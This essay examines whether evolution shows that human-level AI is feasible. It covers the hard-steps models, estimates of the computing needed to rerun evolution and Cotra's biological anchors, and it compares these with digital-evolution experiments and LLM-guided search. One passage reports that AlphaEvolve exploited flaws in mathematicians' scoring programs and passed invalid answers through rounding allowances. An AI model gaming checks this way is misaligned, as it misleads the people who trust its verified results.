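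The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and communicate visually. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, and wild crows deceive one another to protect their food stores. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass a mirror self-recognition test.

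If getting from the first simple nervous systems to learning, memory and tool use had needed extraordinary luck, we would expect only our own ancestors to have done it. Several other lineages did it too. Shulman lists three explanations that fit these animals:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have nervous systems.
- There is a hard step between the intelligence of a crow, an octopus or a chimpanzee and that of a human.
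- The wormlike ancestor had, by extraordinary luck, a type of brain that was easy to extend, and all these animals inherited it.

Eyes show how a lucky inheritance could go unnoticed. They evolved separately in many lineages, and the eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies differ greatly. Yet all of them use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which these animals' common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure mechanism in the same ancestor might have been just as essential to intelligence. They also point out that nervous systems evolved only once, so neurons themselves might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.

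Another possibility is that animal intelligence does not scale. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program that beats people at chess but is hard to adapt to other work. An octopus brain might be a similar dead end, in which case the ease of evolving one would be little evidence of how hard it is to evolve ours.

Some of the luck may also have been environmental. The economist Hanson (1998) notes in *The Great Filter* that the brains of both mammals and birds have grown fairly steadily relative to their bodies since the mass extinction 65 million years ago, which removed competition from the dinosaurs. Crows and elephants may therefore owe their intelligence to the same accident that helped us.

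The fact that no other animal reached human-level intelligence is weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution towards it was hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction and are firmly established as the dominant tool-users. If the first species to reach that level usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even if intelligence evolves easily.

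*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) clarifies how much birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor. It compares when and where neurons form in the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice, and which genes the neurons use. All three animals have sensory circuits with equivalent structures and functions in the pallium, a part of the forebrain that in mammals includes the neocortex. But the neurons in these circuits form at different times and in different regions of the brain. Marco Grillo, a co-author, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop in a "radically different" way (Stockholm University, *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms*, 2025).

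These results suggest that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits separately instead of inheriting them in finished form. That makes the third explanation on Shulman's list somewhat less plausible, although these circuits handle the senses rather than planning or reasoning. Birds and mammals may still share some older components. Labroots (2025) reports that some bird neurons have gene activity similar to that of neurons in the mammalian claustrum and hippocampus, possibly because these types of neuron are very ancient.

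### Picking locks against the clock

Comparing living animals cannot show how hard it was to get from nonliving matter to the first nervous system. The main evidence is how long it took. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life had taken about half the lifetime of the Sun to appear on Earth. He saw no reason why the time evolution needs should be so close to the lifetime of a star. If evolution typically needed far less time, intelligence should have appeared much earlier on Earth. If it typically needs far more, most planets never produce intelligence, but the few that do tend to produce it late in the time available, as Earth did. Carter concluded that intelligent life is extremely rare.

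He attributed this to hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Hanson explains how such steps affect the timetable by imagining someone who has one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks have between one and five dials, each with ten numbers. Hanson looks only at the rare attempts in which all five locks open within the hour.

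| Lock | Average time with no limit | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| Two dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |

The average time left at the end of a successful attempt is also 0.24 hours. The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock but takes the same time in successful attempts. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take about the same time in those attempts. We therefore cannot tell how hard each of evolution's major steps was from the dates when they occurred.

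The dates of the hard steps can give an idea of how many there were. Suppose only one step is hard. It has the same tiny chance of happening in any century, so on the few planets where it happens in time, it is equally likely to happen at any point in the habitable period. If that period has length T, the share of these planets on which the step has happened by time t is t/T. If there are n hard steps in a fixed order, their dates on a planet where they all happen in time are like n dates picked at random from the period and then sorted. The chance that all of them fall before time t is (t/T)^n.

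Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, for a total of 5.6 billion years. If human intelligence took seven hard steps to evolve, the chance of it appearing as early as it did is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 0.22, which is unremarkable. With twelve steps the chance is about 0.07, and with a hundred it is about 3 in 10 billion.

The n random dates also divide the habitable period into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the expected time left after the last step is T/(n + 1). With four hard steps, that is 1.12 billion years, almost exactly the time Earth is thought to have left. Carter originally estimated only one or two steps because he assumed that life on Earth could last as long as the Sun. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, later estimates include one of four steps and another of five to six, and numbers up to twelve are statistically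 acceptable.

It is also unlikely that several hard steps occurred in our recent past. If human intelligence was the last of seven hard steps, the other six would have fallen at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is less than 1 per cent, and the chance that any fell within the last 100 million years is about 13 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was very probably at most one hard step after the split with chimpanzees, and Hanson thinks there was probably at most one in the last 100 million years.

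This rules out a history in which our ancestors needed hundreds of separate unlikely steps, but it does not limit how unlikely any single step was. A step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would produce the same timetable as one with odds of 1 in 100.

The calculation also misses steps that can be tried only once. Shulman and Bostrom describe a scenario in which nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet with life, but most of the designs cannot grow into human-level brains. Whichever design appears first takes over and keeps better ones from evolving. Most planets could then never produce human-level brains, but evolution on the lucky ones would follow an ordinary timetable.

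### Were the steps really improbable?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's reasoning into a calculation. They looked at four transitions: the origin of life, the appearance of eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They assumed that nobody knows even roughly how long each transition should take, so they gave equal probability to every order of magnitude of waiting time, from the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record, taking into account that observers exist only where every transition happened in time.

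The dates ruled out very short waiting times but not very long ones. With three or four transitions, the estimated probability was more than 99 per cent that the waiting times were so long that a planet like Earth would have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence.

The starting assumptions contributed a good deal to this result. In the version with four transitions, they put 82 per cent of the probability on such waiting times before the fossil dates were included. The upper limit on waiting times also matters, because the fossil record fits extremely long waiting times as well as long ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and worked out how low the limit would have to be to change the result. To get even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than 10 per cent chance of evolving, they would have to assume, in the version with three transitions,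 that none takes more than about 40 billion years on average. They consider that assumption unreasonable when biologists know so little about how the transitions happened.

A second, independent case of a transition would be much stronger evidence. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so it cannot be astronomically unlikely. Finding life on Earth unrelated to all known organisms would show the same about the origin of life.

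Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. People think these improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. But other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without leaving a trace. Or the first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available resources, or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could follow, as life did when it filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which it had begun.

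The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how easily evidence that an evolutionary step happened twice could disappear. Its lineage seems to have begun turning free-living photosynthetic bacteria into permanent parts of its cells about 100 million years ago, separately from the event that eventually gave plants their chloroplasts. Biologists long thought that complex cells had done this only once, and they know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species. If these had lived and died out a billion years ago, scientists today would almost certainly not know that it had happened a second time.

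Mills and colleagues attribute humans' late arrival to changes in the environment. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest places where people live permanently. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed some oxygen, and the air had almost none for roughly the first half of Earth's history. Humans therefore could not have appeared on a young Earth, even if they were easy to evolve.

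If this is right, our late arrival is not evidence that intelligence is rare. It would not show that intelligence is common either, because even on a planet where intelligence evolved by extraordinary luck, observers would have had to wait for oxygen. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires that planets like ours be likely to develop oxygen-rich atmospheres. If Earth's oxygen-rich atmosphere was a fluke, the improbable step was geological rather than biological.

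Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a model in which two transitions had to wait for high oxygen levels. Fast transitions became more plausible, but there was still a probability of over 60 per cent that the waiting times were long enough to give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. This figure, too, depends heavily on their very broad starting range.

The two explanations can also be combined. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a response on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that roughly three to nine hard steps still fit Earth's history reasonably well, or fewer if environmental delays took up part of the time. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo a transition. Where such catastrophes occur, successful planets tend to be those that got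 through the vulnerable steps quickly, before the next disaster, so Carter's method would count too few hard steps.

Telescope observations of older Earth-like planets may settle part of the dispute. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on these planets if Mills and colleagues are right, and rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step. Neither result would show how often life with an oxygen supply goes on to develop human-level intelligence.

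### Which kinds of luck matter to an engineer?

Chalmers replied to Shulman and Bostrom in the same journal symposium. He was fairly sympathetic to self-indication and agreed that selection effects do not undermine the evidence from octopuses. But he took the worries about selection effects and the complexity of evolution's history seriously enough to think it "probably best to give" the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and rely mainly on the argument from brain emulation, noting that one sound argument is enough.

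The emulation argument avoids the objection because it starts with a brain that already exists. A design that took luck to find is not necessarily hard to copy. Even if human brains occur on only one planet in 10^1000, neuroscientists on that planet can still study them.

Engineers who do not copy a brain also do not need many of the lucky events that human evolution may have depended on, such as an asteroid removing the dinosaurs or an atmosphere having enough oxygen. Shulman observes that they do not need to design multicellular life either, because they already have computers. Even if the origin of life was a freak event, that would not make a mind any harder to design.

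Luck in the design of nervous systems would matter much more. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models of single neurons predict the neurons' behaviour impressively well, but may still omit something subtle and important. If most brain-like designs stop improving well below the human level, engineers could spend a long time on the wrong ones, although they can abandon a bad design more easily than evolution can. The problem would be larger for anyone trying to rerun evolution on a computer. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a trillion, they might have to simulate about a trillion planets.

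The timing of evolution is also consistent with a hard step between apes and humans. If there was one, engineers could build a machine as capable as a chimpanzee and find that the most difficult part was still ahead. Shulman says that if the hard steps came earlier, machines at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee might give people little warning before machines reached the human level.

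## How much computing would it take to find a mind?

If evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, engineers might produce it again by running a similar search on a computer. They would not have to understand the mind they found, but they would need enough computing to run the search. The amount depends on how many candidates they have to try and how much computing each test takes.

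### A search for one line of Shakespeare

The biologist Richard Dawkins described a small program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that searches for a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, each of which could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible phrases, or about 10^40. A computer that typed a billion random phrases per second would need about 4 × 10^23 years on average to produce the right one, nearly 30 trillion times the age of the universe.

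Dawkins's program is an evolutionary algorithm. He did not publish all its settings, so the numbers in this version are only examples:

1. Start with a random phrase of 28 characters.
2. Make 100 copies of it. In each copy, give every character a 5 per cent chance of changing to a random one.
3. Score each copy by counting the characters that match the target.
4. Keep the copy with the highest score and delete the rest.
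5. Go back to step 2, and stop when all 28 characters match.

Dawkins reported three runs of 43, 64 and 41 generations. With the settings above, a run takes roughly 80 generations, so it finds the line after trying about 8,000 phrases instead of 10^40.

The program is fast because it can improve the characters more or less separately. A copy with one more correct character scores higher whatever the other 27 are, much as Moravec's designer could work on a device in pieces. If only the complete line earned a point, every other phrase would score zero, the program would have no basis for choosing among the copies in step 4, and the search would be no better than random typing. The speed therefore depends on a fitness function that gives credit for partial success.

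This fitness function also contains the answer, since the program counts matches against a target that Dawkins typed in beforehand. He acknowledged that this was misleading because evolution has no distant goal, and said he only wanted to show how much faster selection works when each generation builds on the last.

Engineers who want to evolve a mind have to test how well each candidate performs, because they have no finished mind to compare it with. Such tests take far more computing than counting letters. The engineers also need small improvements to raise a candidate's score at every stage. Shulman and Bostrom describe this smooth path in their scenario where intelligence is not hard to evolve.

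Biological evolution must have had something like partial credit too. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. Even the higher figure is only about the number of possible phrases in Dawkins's puzzle, and a genome is vastly longer than 28 characters. Baum concluded that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force.

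### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate the computing power needed for a straightforward rerun of evolution. They left out most of the history of life. Engineers have electricity, for example, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. If the important discoveries are in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant period is less than a billion years. Baum partly disagrees, arguing that the way genomes are organised, which arose earlier, also made later evolution more effective.

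In an evolutionary algorithm, scoring the candidates usually takes most of the computing. To score an animal's intelligence, the computer would probably have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimated the total number of neurons in animals. They took an estimate of 10^19 living insects and gave each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. This is generous, because most small insects may have only a few thousand. That gave them 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans add little to the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

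The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), a measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic. It ranges from a few FLOPS, for models that treat groups of neurons as single units, to about 10^10 for models that divide each neuron into many compartments. Finally, they wanted the simulation to cover a billion years in one year, so it would have to run a billion times faster than life. The rate required is

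10^25 neurons × cost per neuron × 10^9

The table shows this calculation for each kind of model. Its last column gives the total number of operations (FLOP) over the year, which is about 3 × 10^7 seconds.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the simulation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
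| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. A lower end of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOPS, or one operation every 17 minutes. They would have arrived at 10^31 if they had accidentally counted the reduction in computing from the least demanding models twice.

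The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century of progress in computing at the usual pace would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace would multiply computing power by about 10^15, almost exactly enough to reach 10^31 FLOPS. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years, and reaching 10^44 nearly 190.

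### How much could engineers save?

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence is often not one of them. A better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature. Animals that usually die young have little time to benefit from what they learn. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune defences against evolving parasites. Engineers could avoid all this by selecting only for intelligence.

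Shulman and Bostrom list other kinds of waste. Evolution keeps producing the same lethal mutations, which a programmer could stop trying. It also makes no use of the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. A population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer might notice and adjust the search, or set a series of gradually harder tests. A test could also be much shorter than an animal's life, so an adequate fitness function might need far fewer operations than simulating everything the animal's brain ever does.

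Gradient descent, which trains most current AI, shows how large such a saving can be. An evolutionary algorithm gets a single number, the score, from each candidate. Gradient descent works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in a network would reduce the error, and it does this for all of them at once, with roughly three times the computation needed to run the network. In Dawkins's puzzle, this would be like learning after every guess which way through the alphabet to move each letter. The method works only if the error changes smoothly as the numbers change, so it can't replace selection everywhere.

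The total could also be higher, because the neuron count leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. A sceptic might insist that general intelligence can evolve only in a realistic world, and simulating a world down to its smallest particles would take an infeasible amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. They expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better.

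They thought it plausible that engineers could reduce the computing needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but found no basis for saying whether that meant 5, 10 or 25. That uncertainty is larger than the range in the table. How much a better search reduces the computing depends on the possibilities it has to search through. We can calculate the reduction from selection in Dawkins's puzzle because we know the target and what each letter adds to the score, but nobody knows how often a small change to a mediocre mind produces a slightly better one. The argument from evolutionary algorithms might need a reduction of as many as thirty orders of magnitude.

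### Evolution compared with a training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

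*A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) quotes her reasoning about evolution. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a brain like a nematode's. Together these brains performed about 10^25 operations per second. Over a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. At her estimate of 10^15 operations per second each, today's 7 billion humans would nearly match the animals' combined rate, but humans did not exist for most of that period.

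Shulman and Bostrom's corrected minimum of 10^34 FLOPS is a rate, while Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a total. Over a year, 10^34 FLOPS adds up to 3 × 10^41 FLOP, so the two estimates nearly agree. This is partly a coincidence, because two differences in their assumptions cancel out. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra in effect counted about a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom did, but she allowed about thirty times as much computing for each as their least demanding model does.

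The evolution figure was one of Cotra's six "anchors", each a different guess about which biological quantity to compare with training, and she did not think that training an AI would probably need that much computing. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, summarises the anchors in *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*. Three of them start from a network that does as much computing as a human brain. They differ in how much experience they assume is needed to tell whether a change to the network improved it.

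| Anchor | What training would cost | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
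| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The lifetime anchor counts only the computation a brain does after birth, when it is already very good at learning. The evolution anchor includes the search that produced such a brain, which is why the two differ by a factor of 10^13. Engineers who already had an equally good learning method would need only the computation counted by the lifetime anchor.

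Human-level AI could take more than 10^41 FLOP, though people sometimes treat that figure as an upper limit. Like Shulman and Bostrom's figure, it covers only brains, not their environment, and Cotra accepted that a suitable environment would take far more computing than a simple video game. It also covers only one planet. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a trillion, repeating the search until it succeeds would take an expected 10^53 FLOP or so.

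Actual training runs are much smaller. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Epoch AI gives 2.5 × 10^24 for PaLM, which Google released in 2022. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most capable, used less than 10^26. The LessWrong user backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this includes the reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models probably used more, and suggested that one of them might have used 3 × 10^26.

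Cotra's estimate for evolution is 10^15, or a million billion, times larger than a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Rerunning evolution is therefore as impractical in 2026 as Shulman and Bostrom said it was in 2012.

The gap doesn't measure how far current AI is from human intelligence, because developers did not build these models by repeating evolution. The models learn mostly from what people have written, so they begin with the products of minds that already evolved. Their low computing requirements also don't confirm the reductions in computing that Shulman and Bostrom hoped for. Developers can get a lot of useful ability without repeating evolution's search, which supports the argument from problem difficulty more than the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

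Counting operations is also a poor way to measure progress when methods keep improving. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the efficiency of recent models to better algorithms and no longer considers training compute a sufficient guide to what a model can do. Alexander finds that Cotra predicted spending and the price of computing quite accurately but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200 per cent, which means efficiency tripled annually. At that pace, better algorithms alone would make up for a 10^15-fold shortfall in computing in about 31 years. However, better ways to train a network on text would not necessarily reduce the computing needed to simulate evolving animals.

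### What has evolved inside computers?

Small experiments in digital evolution show that selection can produce new strategies without a target like Dawkins's. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray started a program called Tierra with a single piece of code, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. The copies contained random errors and competed for memory and processor time. Ray had not written any parasites or any rule that rewarded them, but before long Tierra contained parasites of only 45 instructions. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead.

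The best-known experiment of this kind used Avida, a later system in which programs also copy themselves and compete. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues described the experiment in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (*Nature*, 2003). Programs received extra processor time, and so copied themselves faster, for performing any of nine logical operations on numbers they were given. The hardest operation, called EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match. The shortest program the team knew of that performs EQU has 19 instructions, so a program is very unlikely to acquire the ability in a single mutation.

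EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and it did not evolve in any of them. Removing partial credit from Dawkins's puzzle has the same effect, but his fitness function contained the answer. The one used here tested what a program did, and the successful programs performed EQU in many different ways. In one lineage that the team followed in detail, EQU depended on a mutation that had sharply reduced the program's fitness one step earlier.

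Avida supports the claim that blind variation and selection can build complicated abilities from simpler ones. But the experimenters chose which simpler abilities to reward, and they chose useful parts of EQU. Nobody has a similar list of steps from a worm's brain to a human's. The experiment also rewarded only nine operations, so a population that could perform them all would earn nothing for learning to compute anything else.

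Other digital worlds have had the same problem. They produce surprising results for a while, and then only variations on them. Researchers call the missing property open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and more complex things indefinitely, as life on Earth seems to have done for billions of years. One possible explanation is that living things keep creating new opportunities for one another. Trees gave climbing animals a place to live, and those animals became food for others. A simulated world with a fixed list of rewards doesn't generate new opportunities in this way. If this explanation is right, running the same kind of world on a larger computer would not help much.

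One response is to stop rewarding progress towards a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where the most direct way to the exit leads into a dead end. When they rewarded robots for ending up close to the exit, the search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. When they rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, it succeeded in 39. Rewarding progress towards a goal can therefore work worse than ignoring the goal, so rewarding higher scores on intelligence tests may be a poor way to evolve intelligence. But rewarding novelty is useful only when there are few ways to be new. A robot in a maze soon runs out of new places to reach, whereas a program can behave in endless new and useless ways.

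Another response is to let the problems evolve too. POET, a system that Rui Wang, Lehman and colleagues presented in 2019, generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It kept the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and let walkers that had learned on one course try others. Some walkers eventually crossed courses that the same learning method could not master when trained on them directly. The courses could contain only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, so this process would also run out of new challenges.

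### Language models as a source of mutations

More recent systems use language models to produce the variation. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, the candidates are computer programs. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and their scores, then proposes changes. The system runs each new program, scores it automatically, and keeps it for the next round if it is good. Most random changes to a program break it, but a language model that has learned to code usually proposes something sensible.

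AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also improved the way Google assigns jobs to its computers, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented, a coding assistant modifies its own program. Its score on a test of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent, although the language model inside it stayed the same.

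These results are good evidence that an intelligent source of mutations saves an enormous number of trials, as Chalmers and Moravec expected of searches guided by foresight. But they cannot show that a search could find intelligence from scratch, because these searches start with a language model that already has a good deal of it. Any estimate of the computing such a search needs should include the computing used to train that model.

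The systems also depend on a fitness function that a computer can check, and counting multiplications is much easier than scoring good judgement. Even precise scores can have flaws. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025 and found that it was very good at exploiting mistakes in their scoring programs. For instance, if a program allowed for small rounding errors, the search might find an invalid answer that passed only because of that allowance. A test of general intelligence would probably have many more such loopholes.

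### A claimed proof that no one can learn a mind from data

Some critics argue that no practical amount of computing would be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could handle any but small cases. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. They reason that if even she cannot succeed, real engineers can't either.

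Ingenia can use as many examples as she likes of situations and what people did in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves in a human-like way more often than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies to a remark would be human-like, a random reply succeeds 1 per cent of the time, so her program has to do noticeably better than that. Her method can sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as its chance of success is not negligible. These are very low standards, so a proof that she cannot meet them would be impressive.

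The proof relies on a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which theorists already know to be intractable. It supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
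2. Give her method the strings and labels in place of the situations and human behaviour.
3. If a perfect program exists, her method will find one that beats chance. If none exists, it will not.
4. Test whatever program it finds on new strings to see which is the case.
5. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That is impossible, so no such method exists.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) places the mistake in step 2 of the proof. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that this method would also work on arbitrary strings and labels, where it might fail completely. Van Rooij and colleagues show only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

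Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to image classification instead of human behaviour. The mathematics doesn't depend on the examples coming from people, so the same proof would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. Computers have classified ImageNet photographs successfully since 2012.

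Van Rooij and colleagues require only that a fast program be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes very little, since it still allows nonsense that no person would produce, whereas human behaviour is full of structure. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to follow the rules of chess. A kind of problem can be intractable in general and still include many easy cases, so a proof about the worst case does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Ingenia's perfect data therefore does not make her task simply easier than a real engineer's, because she also has to cope with patterns that may never occur in human life.

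Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from examples. But people have poor working memory and would need pen and paper to follow them. If the data included their written steps, learning might become much easier. The data might also contain the algorithm as computer code. If someone encrypted messages with a secret random key, no learner could predict the results, but Guerzhoy does not think this would reveal anything interesting about human cognition.

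A successful proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learner favour some patterns over others. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about all possible patterns has little bearing on a learner whose biases suit the patterns it encounters. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a structure well suited to natural images.

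Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right biases for learning human-like cognition, and does not claim to have shown that learning it is tractable. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, which suggests that such biases exist. But children inherit their biases from evolution, so their success does not show how much computing engineers would need to find equally good ones.

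## Is there room above human intelligence?

Even if the evolutionary argument succeeds, it shows only that human-level intelligence can be engineered. Human beings are the best example of general intelligence in nature, but like LeConte's birds, they neither set an upper limit nor show that anything better is possible, so anyone who thinks better minds are possible needs a further argument.

### Improving a method that works

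Chalmers gets from AI to AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by considering how people would produce the first human-level system. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so obtain more intelligent systems. His case for the extension premise is:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend that method.
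3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so the dispute is about the first. Some ways of making a human-level mind are clearly not extendible. Biological reproduction is one, because, as Chalmers remarks, getting better at it would not make the babies more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent, but it could still help indirectly. People could run emulated brains on faster hardware, edit them, or study them to learn how thinking works, though any gain beyond the human level would then come from that additional step.

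Chalmers expects most other methods to be extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program, and someone who had produced AI by machine learning could refine the learning algorithm or continue the training. A network that learned only by imitating people might be another exception, unless its developers added something like AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

Chalmers doubts that humans are at a local peak of intelligence, because a mind's design can vary in an enormous number of ways and some of those changes would probably make it more intelligent. Designers can also jump to a distant design that no series of small improvements would reach. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he describes all the human minds so far as "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. The size of that space is, by itself, weak evidence that more intelligent minds are possible, because most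 of the minds in it may be worse than ours.

### What holds a brain back

Evolution had to make minds out of living cells and fit them inside a body. Engineers have neither restriction.

| Feature | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rate | A neuron typically fires at most a few hundred times per second | A chip goes through several billion cycles per second |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | About 200 million metres per second |
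| Size | About 1.4 kilograms, inside a skull | As large as a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | 100 million watts or more for a large data centre |
| Copying | Nobody can copy one | Developers can copy the files exactly |
| Editing | Slow and indirect, by teaching, drugs or surgery | Developers can change any number in the network |

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, lists most of these advantages and adds that human heads have to fit through the birth canal.

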